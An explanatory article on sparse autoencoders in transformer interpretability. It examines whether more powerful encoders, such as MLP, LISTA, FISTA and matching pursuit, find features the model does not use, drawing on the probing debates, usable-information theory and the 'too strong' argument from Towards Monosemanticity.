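# Do more powerful encoders in sparse autoencoders find features that the transformer does not use?

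## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of encoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, which researchers hope a person can understand separately. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks. Researchers there mostly apply them to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The SAE's encoder computes which parts are present in the transformer's internal state and how strongly, and its decoder adds them up to rebuild that state. Most SAEs have a very simple encoder. Researchers disagree over whether a more powerful one would describe the transformer better or would start to describe things the transformer does not use.

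### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 numbers. Later layers get their information about the text only from these vectors, so a person who could read activations could in principle follow much of what the model does.

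In some parts of the network, each number in an activation is the output of a single neuron. Some neurons stand for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret an activation number by number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer who sees it fire learns very little about which of the four is present.

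The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the model may represent, and interpretability researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. They hypothesize that networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, in which case there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

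To show that this can happen, they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

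The price of the arrangement is interference. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of features with strengths $f_j$ along directions $d_j$ of length one. To read feature $i$, one takes the dot product of $x$ with its direction, and the result is

$$d_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, f_j .$$

The second term is the contribution of all the other active features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. These false readings are tolerable if features are rarely active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard argument that only a small subset of features is active on any one input, so most possible collisions never occur.

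It is less certain how far the toy model's results apply to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents superposition as a hypothesis. The review also reports that many of the directions researchers have since found are much less polysemantic than individual neurons. This is roughly what we would expect if superposition occurs, but it does not prove that it does.

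### The SAE in equations

If activations are sums of feature directions, the sensible thing is to look for the directions. An SAE does so with two formulas. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values $f(x)$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d .$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent, the SAE's own unit, which may or may not correspond to a feature of the model. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the direction along which the encoder reads latent $i$. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The columns together form the dictionary. Reading direction and writing direction need not coincide, and the freedom to set them apart gives the encoder some room to dodge interference. (Bricken and colleagues subtract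 $b_d$ from $x$ before encoding, which only changes the value of the encoder's bias.)

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values, and it drives most latents to zero on any given activation. The columns of the dictionary are usually constrained to length one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latent values smaller and the columns longer.

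The dictionary is normally overcomplete, meaning it has more columns than the activation has dimensions, often many more. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes SAEs with up to 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations.

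An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from few latents, and its loss does not depend on what the transformer's later layers do with those activations. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the later layers could then serve as an independent check. But it also means that a low loss alone does not show that the transformer uses the features the SAE finds.

### Sparse coding, and the two tasks inside it

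The SAE is a shortcut to an older problem. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding in 1996 as an account of how the visual system might represent natural images. One starts from a set of data vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and looks for a dictionary $D$ together with a code $h_i$ for every vector, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i - D h_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h_i \rVert_1 ,$$

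where the columns of $D$ again have limited length. Up to constants this is the SAE loss. What differs is where the codes come from. In sparse coding each $h_i$ is free, and a solver searches for the best one for that particular vector. In an SAE the code has to be the output of one fixed function, the encoder, which must serve for all vectors alike.

The formula involves two tasks. Inference means finding which columns of a fixed dictionary $D$, at what strengths $h$, make up the activation $x$. Because $D$ has more columns than dimensions, the equation $x = Dh$ has infinitely many solutions, and only the sparsity requirement selects one. Dictionary learning means keeping the codes $h$ fixed and finding columns that reconstruct the data better. Classical methods alternate between the two tasks until neither step brings much improvement.

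In statistical terms, an SAE's inference is amortised, meaning that the encoder is trained once and then computes the code for each new activation in a single pass. This code can be less accurate than the best sparse code for the same activation, and the difference in quality between the two is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the standard encoder cannot eliminate this gap in general, even where the exact code is recoverable.

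An SAE can miss a feature for two separate reasons. The dictionary may have no column for it, or the encoder may fail to activate the column that is there. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing either the dictionary or the encoder while keeping the other fixed. For example, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) freezes the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaces its encoder with an iterative solver that computes the codes, so the latents stay the same and only their values change.

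Training with a stronger encoder from the start is a different experiment from adding one after the dictionary has been trained. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the codes are used to update the dictionary, so inference errors distort its columns, and bad columns limit what any inference method can recover. Training with a stronger encoder can therefore produce entirely different latents. The phrase "a stronger encoder finds more features" can refer to either experiment, so it is worth checking which one the speaker means.

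### Encoders from weak to strong

The weakest encoder in common use is the one above, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Versions differ in the nonlinearity. ReLU keeps every positive value. JumpReLU keeps values that exceed a threshold learned for each latent and sets the others to zero. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and discards the rest, which fixes the number of active latents and makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations more accurately than ReLU at the same sparsity. These one-layer encoders remain the norm. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a linear map with a sparsifying nonlinearity as typical for interpretability work, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a large project, uses the same design.

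An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network) encoder puts at least one hidden layer between the activation and the latents. With one hidden layer, it computes $f(x) = \sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The hidden layer can combine readings of the activation before the encoder computes any latent. O'Neill and colleagues trained an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units and 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small.

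Unrolled encoders go further and imitate a solver. The best known is LISTA, short for learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010. In the version that *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) sets out, the first step is an ordinary one-layer encoder, and a fixed number of corrections follow:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e + S z_{t-1}).$$

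The learned matrix $S$ lets latents affect one another. If latent 1 is active and overlaps with latent 2, a negative entry in $S$ can subtract from latent 2 the part of its reading that latent 1 already accounts for. With no corrections, LISTA is the standard SAE encoder. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) works out this relationship in detail.

Full iterative inference drops the learned encoder and solves for each code separately. FISTA, a fast relative of the algorithm that LISTA imitates, starts from a code of zeros and repeats one update. The basic form of the update is

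$$h \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(h - \eta\, D^{\top}(D h - x)\big).$$

Each ISTA step rebuilds the activation from the current code, projects the remaining error onto every dictionary direction, and adjusts all latents in proportion to the step size $\eta$. It then shrinks every value by $\eta\lambda$ and zeroes any smaller than that (the operation $S_{\eta\lambda}$). FISTA adds momentum, so each step also continues partly in the direction of the previous one. It converges to the minimum of the sparse coding objective, typically after a hundred steps or more. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that LISTA reaches similar quality in ten to twenty layers.

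Matching pursuit chooses dictionary columns greedily, one per step. At each step, it picks the column that best matches what is left of the activation and subtracts that column's contribution. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) use this loop as an SAE's encoder and train the dictionary through it. Gradient pursuit selects columns the same way, but after each pick it also adjusts the strengths of the columns already chosen, with a step that reduces the remaining error.

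The pentagon example shows how extra computation in the encoder can help detect a weak feature. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 0.25. To avoid ever reporting feature 2 falsely, a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder must ignore readings up to 0.31, because either neighbour at full strength can cause one that large. It therefore misses feature 2 here. Changing the weights does not help, because tilting the reading direction away from one neighbour tilts it towards the other. Matching pursuit compares the five readings, finds that feature 2 has the largest, and subtracts that feature, leaving nothing to explain. TopK with *k* = 1 would also succeed here, because ranking the readings is a crude form of competition. It becomes less reliable when several features are active at once, because an inactive latent that overlaps with two active ones can outrank a weak but active latent.

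"Strength" in this ordering means computation per activation, which covers two rather different abilities. An MLP encoder can learn any regularity in the training data that helps reconstruction, even one unrelated to a proper sparse decomposition. FISTA has no learned parameters of its own, and the dictionary, the activation and $\lambda$ fully determine its output. A concern about one encoder therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

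All these encoders can use the same kind of decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the encoder's list of latent values as $W_d f(x) + b_d$. O'Neill and colleagues stress that complex encoders can therefore keep the linear decoder that applications such as steering depend on, where a researcher adds a latent's direction to the activation to change the model's behaviour. Each encoder is compatible with the claim that features are directions that add up, and they differ only in how they read the features back from the activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods before they settled on a one-layer encoder, partly because it scaled to billions of activations and partly because they were concerned that iterative methods could recover features the model cannot access.

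The pentagon example also gives some support to that concern. Suppose the network writes features 1 and 3, the two neighbours of feature 2, each at strength 1. Their sum equals feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. Matching pursuit and FISTA will both report feature 2, because one latent is sparser than two, even though the network wrote features 1 and 3. Exact coincidences of this kind should be much rarer in real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But we don't know the true features of a language model, so when a stronger encoder activates a latent that the one-layer encoder leaves at zero, we can't check whether that feature is in the model or is an artefact of the encoder.

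## What it means for a transformer to use a feature

Whether a latent is an artefact depends on what counts as the transformer using a feature, and researchers mean several things by that. Some define a feature as something the model uses. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses a view on which a feature is a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model, so no feature can be unused. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) instead defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to every text, such as 1 for a question and 0 for anything else, whether or not a model represents it. This definition is more useful here because it leaves open what the model does with the feature.

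### Five claims about a feature

Write $x(\ell)$ for the activation that a text $\ell$ produces at some layer, and $z_i(\ell)$ for the value of feature $i$ on that text. The feature is *decodable* if some function $g$, however complicated, recovers its value to within a small error $\epsilon$ on all the texts under study:

$$|g(x(\ell)) - z_i(\ell)| < \epsilon .$$

*Linear representation* is a claim about how the activation is put together. It holds for a set of features if each has a representation vector $a_j$ and the activation is the sum of these vectors, weighted by the feature values:

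$$x(\ell) = \sum_j z_j(\ell)\, a_j = A z(\ell).$$

The decoder of an SAE assumes this. *Linear accessibility* concerns how to get a feature back out. It requires a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value:

$$|b_i \cdot x(\ell) - z_i(\ell)| < \epsilon .$$

A neuron in the next layer first computes a dot product of this kind, so it can detect a linearly accessible feature in one step.

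A feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, though researchers often treat the two properties as equivalent. In the pentagon of the toy model, every activation is a sum of feature directions, and matching pursuit recovers a single active feature exactly. But even when only one feature is active, at strength 1, the best possible probe vector for a feature is off by 0.45 on some inputs. A longer vector would give a larger error on the two features on the far side of the pentagon, and a shorter one would give too low a value for its own feature. Garg and colleagues prove that the difference persists in high dimensions, where linear accessibility needs considerably more dimensions than linear representation once many features are active together.

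They also show that a feature's probe vector need not equal its representation vector. Suppose a model writes "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. These directions overlap, but the probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference. Interference stays low as long as each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the *representation* vectors of the other features.

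A feature is *computable downstream* if a later component of the model could calculate it from the activation, given suitable weights. The component might be one neuron, one attention head (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) or all the remaining layers together. These differ greatly in what they can compute, so saying that a feature is computable downstream means little unless we specify the component.

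Finally, the model *uses* the feature if some later part, with its actual weights, reads the feature and the output depends on that reading. It is not enough for the output to depend on the feature. Suppose the later layers read only "cat", using the vector $(1, 0)$. Adding "happy" to the activation then raises the "cat" reading by 0.6 and may change the output, although no part of the model reads "happy".

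The order runs only roughly from weak to strong. A linearly accessible feature is computable downstream, and any feature computable downstream is decodable. But a linearly represented feature may not be decodable, because when too many features are active at once, different combinations can add up to the same activation. Linear accessibility and use are independent. A model may not use a feature that a single dot product could read, and may depend on one that takes two layers to compute. In the second case, people can reasonably disagree about whether the model used the feature at the earlier layer or only created it afterwards.

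### Features that are present but unused

A small example shows that the other four claims can all be true of a feature that the transformer does not use. Suppose the activation $x$ has two coordinates, with feature 1 on the first and feature 2 on the second, and every later neuron begins by computing $w \cdot x$ with $w = (1, 0)$. Feature 2 has its own direction, the probe vector $(0, 1)$ reads it perfectly, and a later neuron with different weights could compute it. But with the actual weights, feature 2 does not affect the output.

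Such directions can easily arise in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector rather than replacing it, so information that only an early layer used can remain in the activations many layers later.

A decoder can also find a property that the model never computes. Suppose an early activation identifies a number token, such as 91, and no later layer tests for divisibility. A deep decoder trained on enough labelled examples could learn to identify the primes. Primality would then be decodable from the activation, but the decoder would be computing it, so its success would show only that the activation identifies the number. A wide enough transformer layer could also compute primality with the right weights, but this model's layers do not.

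### The dispute over probes

Researchers had this argument about probes before they had it about SAEs. A probe is a classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to predict a labelled property, such as each word's part of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode grammar, or only that the probe has learned grammar.

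To find out, they gave the probes a second task with meaningless labels. For every word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and they assigned that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

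| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real grammar and by 21.6 points on random labels, so its small advantage on grammar may not come from the activations. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 92.8 percent even after all the probes were tuned for selectivity. The simplest probe scored 91.0 and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 90.5. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simplest probe cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo, and that a stronger probe is sometimes justified.

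The large MLP often labelled the word "Systems" in a name like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP found one cue for plurals and another for proper names and combined them. If so, the activations contained the two cues but not the category that the MLP predicted. An MLP encoder in an SAE could in principle combine cues in the same way.

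Linear probes can also mislead. One reached 96.3 percent accuracy on a network that ran ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights. Those layers had learned nothing about context, so most of the information the probe used must have come from the identity of the words.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that one should always take the most accurate probe available. On their account, probing estimates the mutual information between a property $T$ and the activation $R$, which is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

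$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly. But a probe's average log loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can never be smaller, because it equals $H(T \mid R)$ plus a penalty for every way in which the probe's predictions depart from the true probabilities. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

and a better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the truth. A simple probe merely underestimates the information. From this point of view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an activation that encodes it.

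The argument is valid, but it applies to any network that gives different inputs different activations, whatever the network has learned. BERT, the transformer in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, almost certainly gives no two sentences the same activations. In principle, one could recover the sentence from the activations, so they hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

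Real probes are far from perfect. In the paper's estimates, BERT contained more information about parts of speech than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignores context, in only five of eleven languages. Some of the estimated differences were negative, which the theory rules out, so even the best probes missed information that was there. The paper ends with a call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, which it does not attempt itself.

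They also objected to control tasks, pointing out that memorising words is part of knowing a language and that selectivity penalises a probe for being good at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe, after its own kind of probe scored 74 percent on random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations.

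Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe of taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from a model's written reasoning. A probe might succeed just by detecting how far along the reasoning is, so one of the paper's controls gives every state at a given position the same random label.

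### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that helps to explain why both sides had a point. Their example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. They therefore measure information relative to a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use:

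$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with Gaussian noise, the result is proportional to the share of variance that a linear fit explains. Decodability and linear accessibility thus ask the same question of two different readers.

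Usable information can rise as a network processes its input, even though ordinary information cannot. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a feature is 1 when the signs differ and 0 when they agree. The activation holds 0 bits of usable information about this feature for a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, because no such classifier can bring its average log loss below the 1 bit it would get by guessing. If the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, half the sum of these two neurons equals the feature, so a linear classifier can now extract the full 1 bit. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the layer has created usable information, much as decryption does.

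The natural choice of $\mathcal{V}$ for studying a model is the set of functions the model itself can compute. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that might read the activation. They trained an attention head as a probe and measured how much information it could extract about a sentence's syntax tree. They estimated that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of this information, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT. It extracted far less from an untrained network with the same architecture.

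They then replaced the probe's weights with those of BERT's own attention heads, but no head produced anything that closely resembled a syntax tree. By their measure, the information was computable downstream, but they found no head that computed it. They leave open the possibility that several heads each use part of the tree. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes a property from the activations and observes the effect on the model's predictions. It also finds that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property.

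Even a causal test needs some limit on the decoder. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher uses a decoder to translate an activation into the algorithm's variables, swaps in the value of one variable from another input, translates back, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network passes for every algorithm. One experiment used an algorithm for working out which of two people received something. Language models with random weights cannot do this task, but they matched the algorithm's predictions on 100 percent of the swaps because the translation did the computation.

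A linear decoder gives an SAE some protection against this, because changing a latent can only move the activation along one fixed direction. The encoder has no comparable limit. Much of the disagreement over encoders is in effect about which $\mathcal{V}$ to restrict the encoder to, either what a single layer can read or what all the remaining layers can compute together.

### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

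An SAE encoder with hidden layers can combine readings of the activation, as Hewitt and Liang suspected their MLP probe of doing. As with the probe, the encoder's success does not show that the transformer combines them too.

But an SAE has no labels, so its encoder cannot learn part-of-speech tagging or primality simply because a researcher asked for it. It also has to account for the activation. Suppose the other latents leave a remainder $r$ unexplained, and consider switching on latent $i$ at strength $f$, with a dictionary column $d_i$ of length one. The loss changes by

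$$\lVert r - f d_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda f - \lVert r \rVert_2^2 = f^2 - (2\, d_i \cdot r - \lambda) f .$$

This is negative for some positive $f$ only if $d_i \cdot r > \lambda/2$. However powerful the encoder is, a latent lowers the loss only on activations where the remainder has a large enough component along the latent's column. A latent for prime numbers would lower the loss only if the activations for primes shared a component that the other latents had not already explained. This condition does not apply to probes, so in this respect the worry about strong probes exaggerates the danger for SAEs.

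The condition still allows a kind of memorisation. A column can store the typical activation of a frequent phrase, so that one latent replaces the several that would describe its parts, and training for sparsity favours this. A stronger encoder may memorise phrases better because it can recognise them more exactly, but a one-layer encoder can memorise them too.

Selectivity has no direct counterpart for SAEs, because there is no accuracy on a real task to compare with accuracy on a random one. The closest equivalent is to train the same SAE on a transformer with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is one such study, and its title states its finding. An SAE can evidently score well on automated interpretability metrics without having found anything the transformer learned.

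### Features of the activations and features of the model

The reconstruction condition ties latents to the activations but not to what the transformer does next. Chughtai and Bushnaq made this their central objection in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe the statistics of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which its own computations are organised around. One could look for features of the activations by seeking the shortest description of the activations, and for features of the model by seeking the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network.

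One of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples is a layer of ten neurons that receives a number $x$ and must produce $x^2$. Each neuron computes a function $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$, and the next weights add up the ten results in the right proportions. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the rest of the network, and the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect. The activations alone don't show which direction matters, so an SAE will probably return several directions, none of them the right one. In a realistic network, thousands of such circuits would overlap, and they expect that many of the unused directions would look fairly interpretable, because they would respond to inputs related to the relevant subtask.

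As another example, suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will tend to learn one for each kind of object, since that needs one active latent per input instead of two. Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that sparsity does not always favour such compound latents. If three colours and three shapes were present at once and in every pairing, six separate latents would be active, compared with nine compound ones. Their point is that the sparser description, whichever it is, need not be the one the model uses.

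These are thought experiments, and commenters on the essay disputed how much they prove. Several found the examples plausible but thought they did not justify the title. One argued that a researcher can distinguish features of the model from features of the data by changing them and observing the output. Another did not mind if an SAE found "red square" where the model had "red" and "square", since a person could still learn from it which concepts the model represents. A reader who had tried the ten-neuron example reported that gradients do reveal the direction that matters.

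Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that individual neurons also describe the activations completely, and nobody regards them as a satisfactory decomposition. Researchers who must consult the later computations to find the right features have in effect conceded that activations alone are not enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they put "may be" in the title. The reply about gradients seems to me to support their view more than it refutes it, since a gradient carries information about the later layers that the activations lack.

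None of these examples requires a powerful encoder. In the ten-neuron layer, a single dot product can read any of the nine unused directions, so a one-layer encoder can find features that the model does not use, just as an MLP can. One of the commenters concluded that with good controls, researchers could safely search for the nonlinear probes that beat the control by the most, but that without controls, the same search would lead to ever more expressive probes that give no information about the model's computation.

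## The argument that stronger methods recover too much

The case for keeping the encoder weak on purpose goes back to a few sentences in *Towards Monosemanticity*. There Bricken and colleagues explained their concern that iterative methods might be "too strong". Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Recovering the active features from an activation exactly is a compressed sensing problem, and exact compressed sensing is NP-hard.
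2. The transformer is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem.
3. A method that comes closer to solving it than the transformer does may therefore recover features that the transformer cannot.
4. An SAE has much the same architecture as an MLP layer in a transformer, so it should be about as good as such a layer at recovering features from superposition.

Compressed sensing means recovering a long vector from a much shorter one, which is possible only because most entries of the long vector are zero. For an SAE, the long vector is the list of latent values and the short one is the activation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU and multiplies the result by a second matrix, and an SAE does the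 same.

The idea is slightly older than the paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal notes, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah preferred SAEs to full dictionary learning because they expected SAEs to be better at finding only true features. They also reported that SAEs were more fragile and more sensitive to training settings, and they hoped for a method that would combine the SAE's advantage with the reliable training of the classical methods.

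### Scale and overfitting

Bricken and colleagues also had practical reasons for choosing an SAE. They believed finding the features of a model trained on varied text takes a very large dataset, and an SAE can easily train on one. They sampled their 8 billion activations from 40 million passages of text and found that more data made the features subjectively sharper and easier to interpret. They also reported that standard dictionary learning methods had significant problems with overfitting.

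Researchers originally used encoders for speed. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes how researchers trained encoders to predict sparse codes because the classical methods needed a lot of computation, both to learn the dictionary and to compute the codes. Some researchers still used iterative inference on transformers before 2023. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, the blogger credwood describes how Yun and colleagues applied FISTA to BERT's activations, with about two days of training on a single graphics card.

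Neither computing demands nor overfitting supports the claim that iterative methods are too strong. Computing demands depend on hardware and programming. A researcher can detect overfitting by checking whether a dictionary fits the training activations better than held-out ones. A feature that the transformer cannot access could pass that check perfectly, because it may be a real regularity of the activations.

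### What NP-hardness shows

The first premise is correct about the exact problem. With 4,096 latents, there are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose ten active ones, and no known method avoids something like a search through the combinations in every case. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many cases are much easier. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, cite a condition under which efficient methods find the right answer. Let $k$ be the number of active latents and $\mu$ the largest overlap between any two dictionary columns, measured as the absolute value of their dot product. If

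$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

then the sparse code is unique, and two efficient methods recover it. One is orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits the strengths of all chosen columns after each pick. The other is L1 minimisation, which minimises the sum of the latent values instead of counting how many are active. An early SAE study by Sharkey and colleagues, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had already pointed to a textbook proof that L1 minimisation can recover the true features.

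The condition is strict, though. With 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions, $\mu$ is always above 0.041, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active latents. If two columns overlap by 0.5, it covers only one. Real dictionaries probably contain such pairs, since Bricken and colleagues found three latents with similar columns for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Valentin and colleagues call $\mu$ a blunt measure because it depends only on the pair that overlaps most. The methods may still succeed when the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

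The bigger problem with the argument is that the classical methods don't solve the NP-hard problem either. FISTA and matching pursuit take a modest number of steps on each activation, each requiring little compute, and they return an approximate answer where the exact problem is hard. So the second premise compares the transformer with an exact solver, which nobody runs, and leaves open whether FISTA can recover more than the transformer can.

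The iterative methods take many steps in sequence, whereas an MLP layer applies its nonlinearity once. This is a more modest claim than the one about NP-hardness, but it is enough reason to worry that these methods find features the transformer does not use.

*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee et al., 2017) proves that a single layer of ReLU units can identify which entries of a sparse code are active, provided the dictionary columns are nearly perpendicular and few entries are active. Under these conditions, an iterative method that gets the right answer will activate the same latents as a good one-layer encoder. The worry that stronger methods recover too much therefore applies only to activations whose active features an iterative method can identify but a single layer can't.

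### How closely an SAE resembles an MLP layer

The fourth premise supports the claim that an SAE is *not* too strong. Any single latent in a ReLU SAE performs the same computation as a ReLU neuron, so it could be a neuron in the next layer if that layer read the same activation.

The resemblance is weaker for the SAE as a whole. The largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had 256 times as many units as the 512-neuron layer it was supposed to resemble, and that layer could not compute all those latents separately. This doesn't make any particular latent inaccessible to the transformer, but the SAE can recover far more features at once than the layer could.

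The SAE and the transformer also have different training objectives. The SAE learns to reconstruct activations, which encourages its encoder to separate features that the transformer may not need to separate. Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder's reading directions for the three base64 latents were further apart than the corresponding dictionary columns, which helped to distinguish the latents. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the study on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's reading direction and its dictionary column. A transformer learns to predict text, so its neurons may not separate features in this way even if they are just as capable of it.

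The appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* describes the SAE encoder as a linear, amortised approximation to a multi-step sparse coding algorithm. On this view, the encoder uses less compute to approximate the methods that are supposed to be too strong, and the argument relies on the approximation being poor. The argument also requires that the features a one-layer encoder misses are the ones the transformer cannot access. It does not show this, and two systems of equal power can miss different features.

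Some newer SAEs resemble an MLP layer even less. In a TopK encoder, whether one latent is active depends on the values of the others, which is not true of neurons in a standard MLP layer. If resembling an MLP layer were the reason to trust that an encoder finds only features the transformer uses, TopK encoders would already need a separate justification.

### The missing reader in a one-layer transformer

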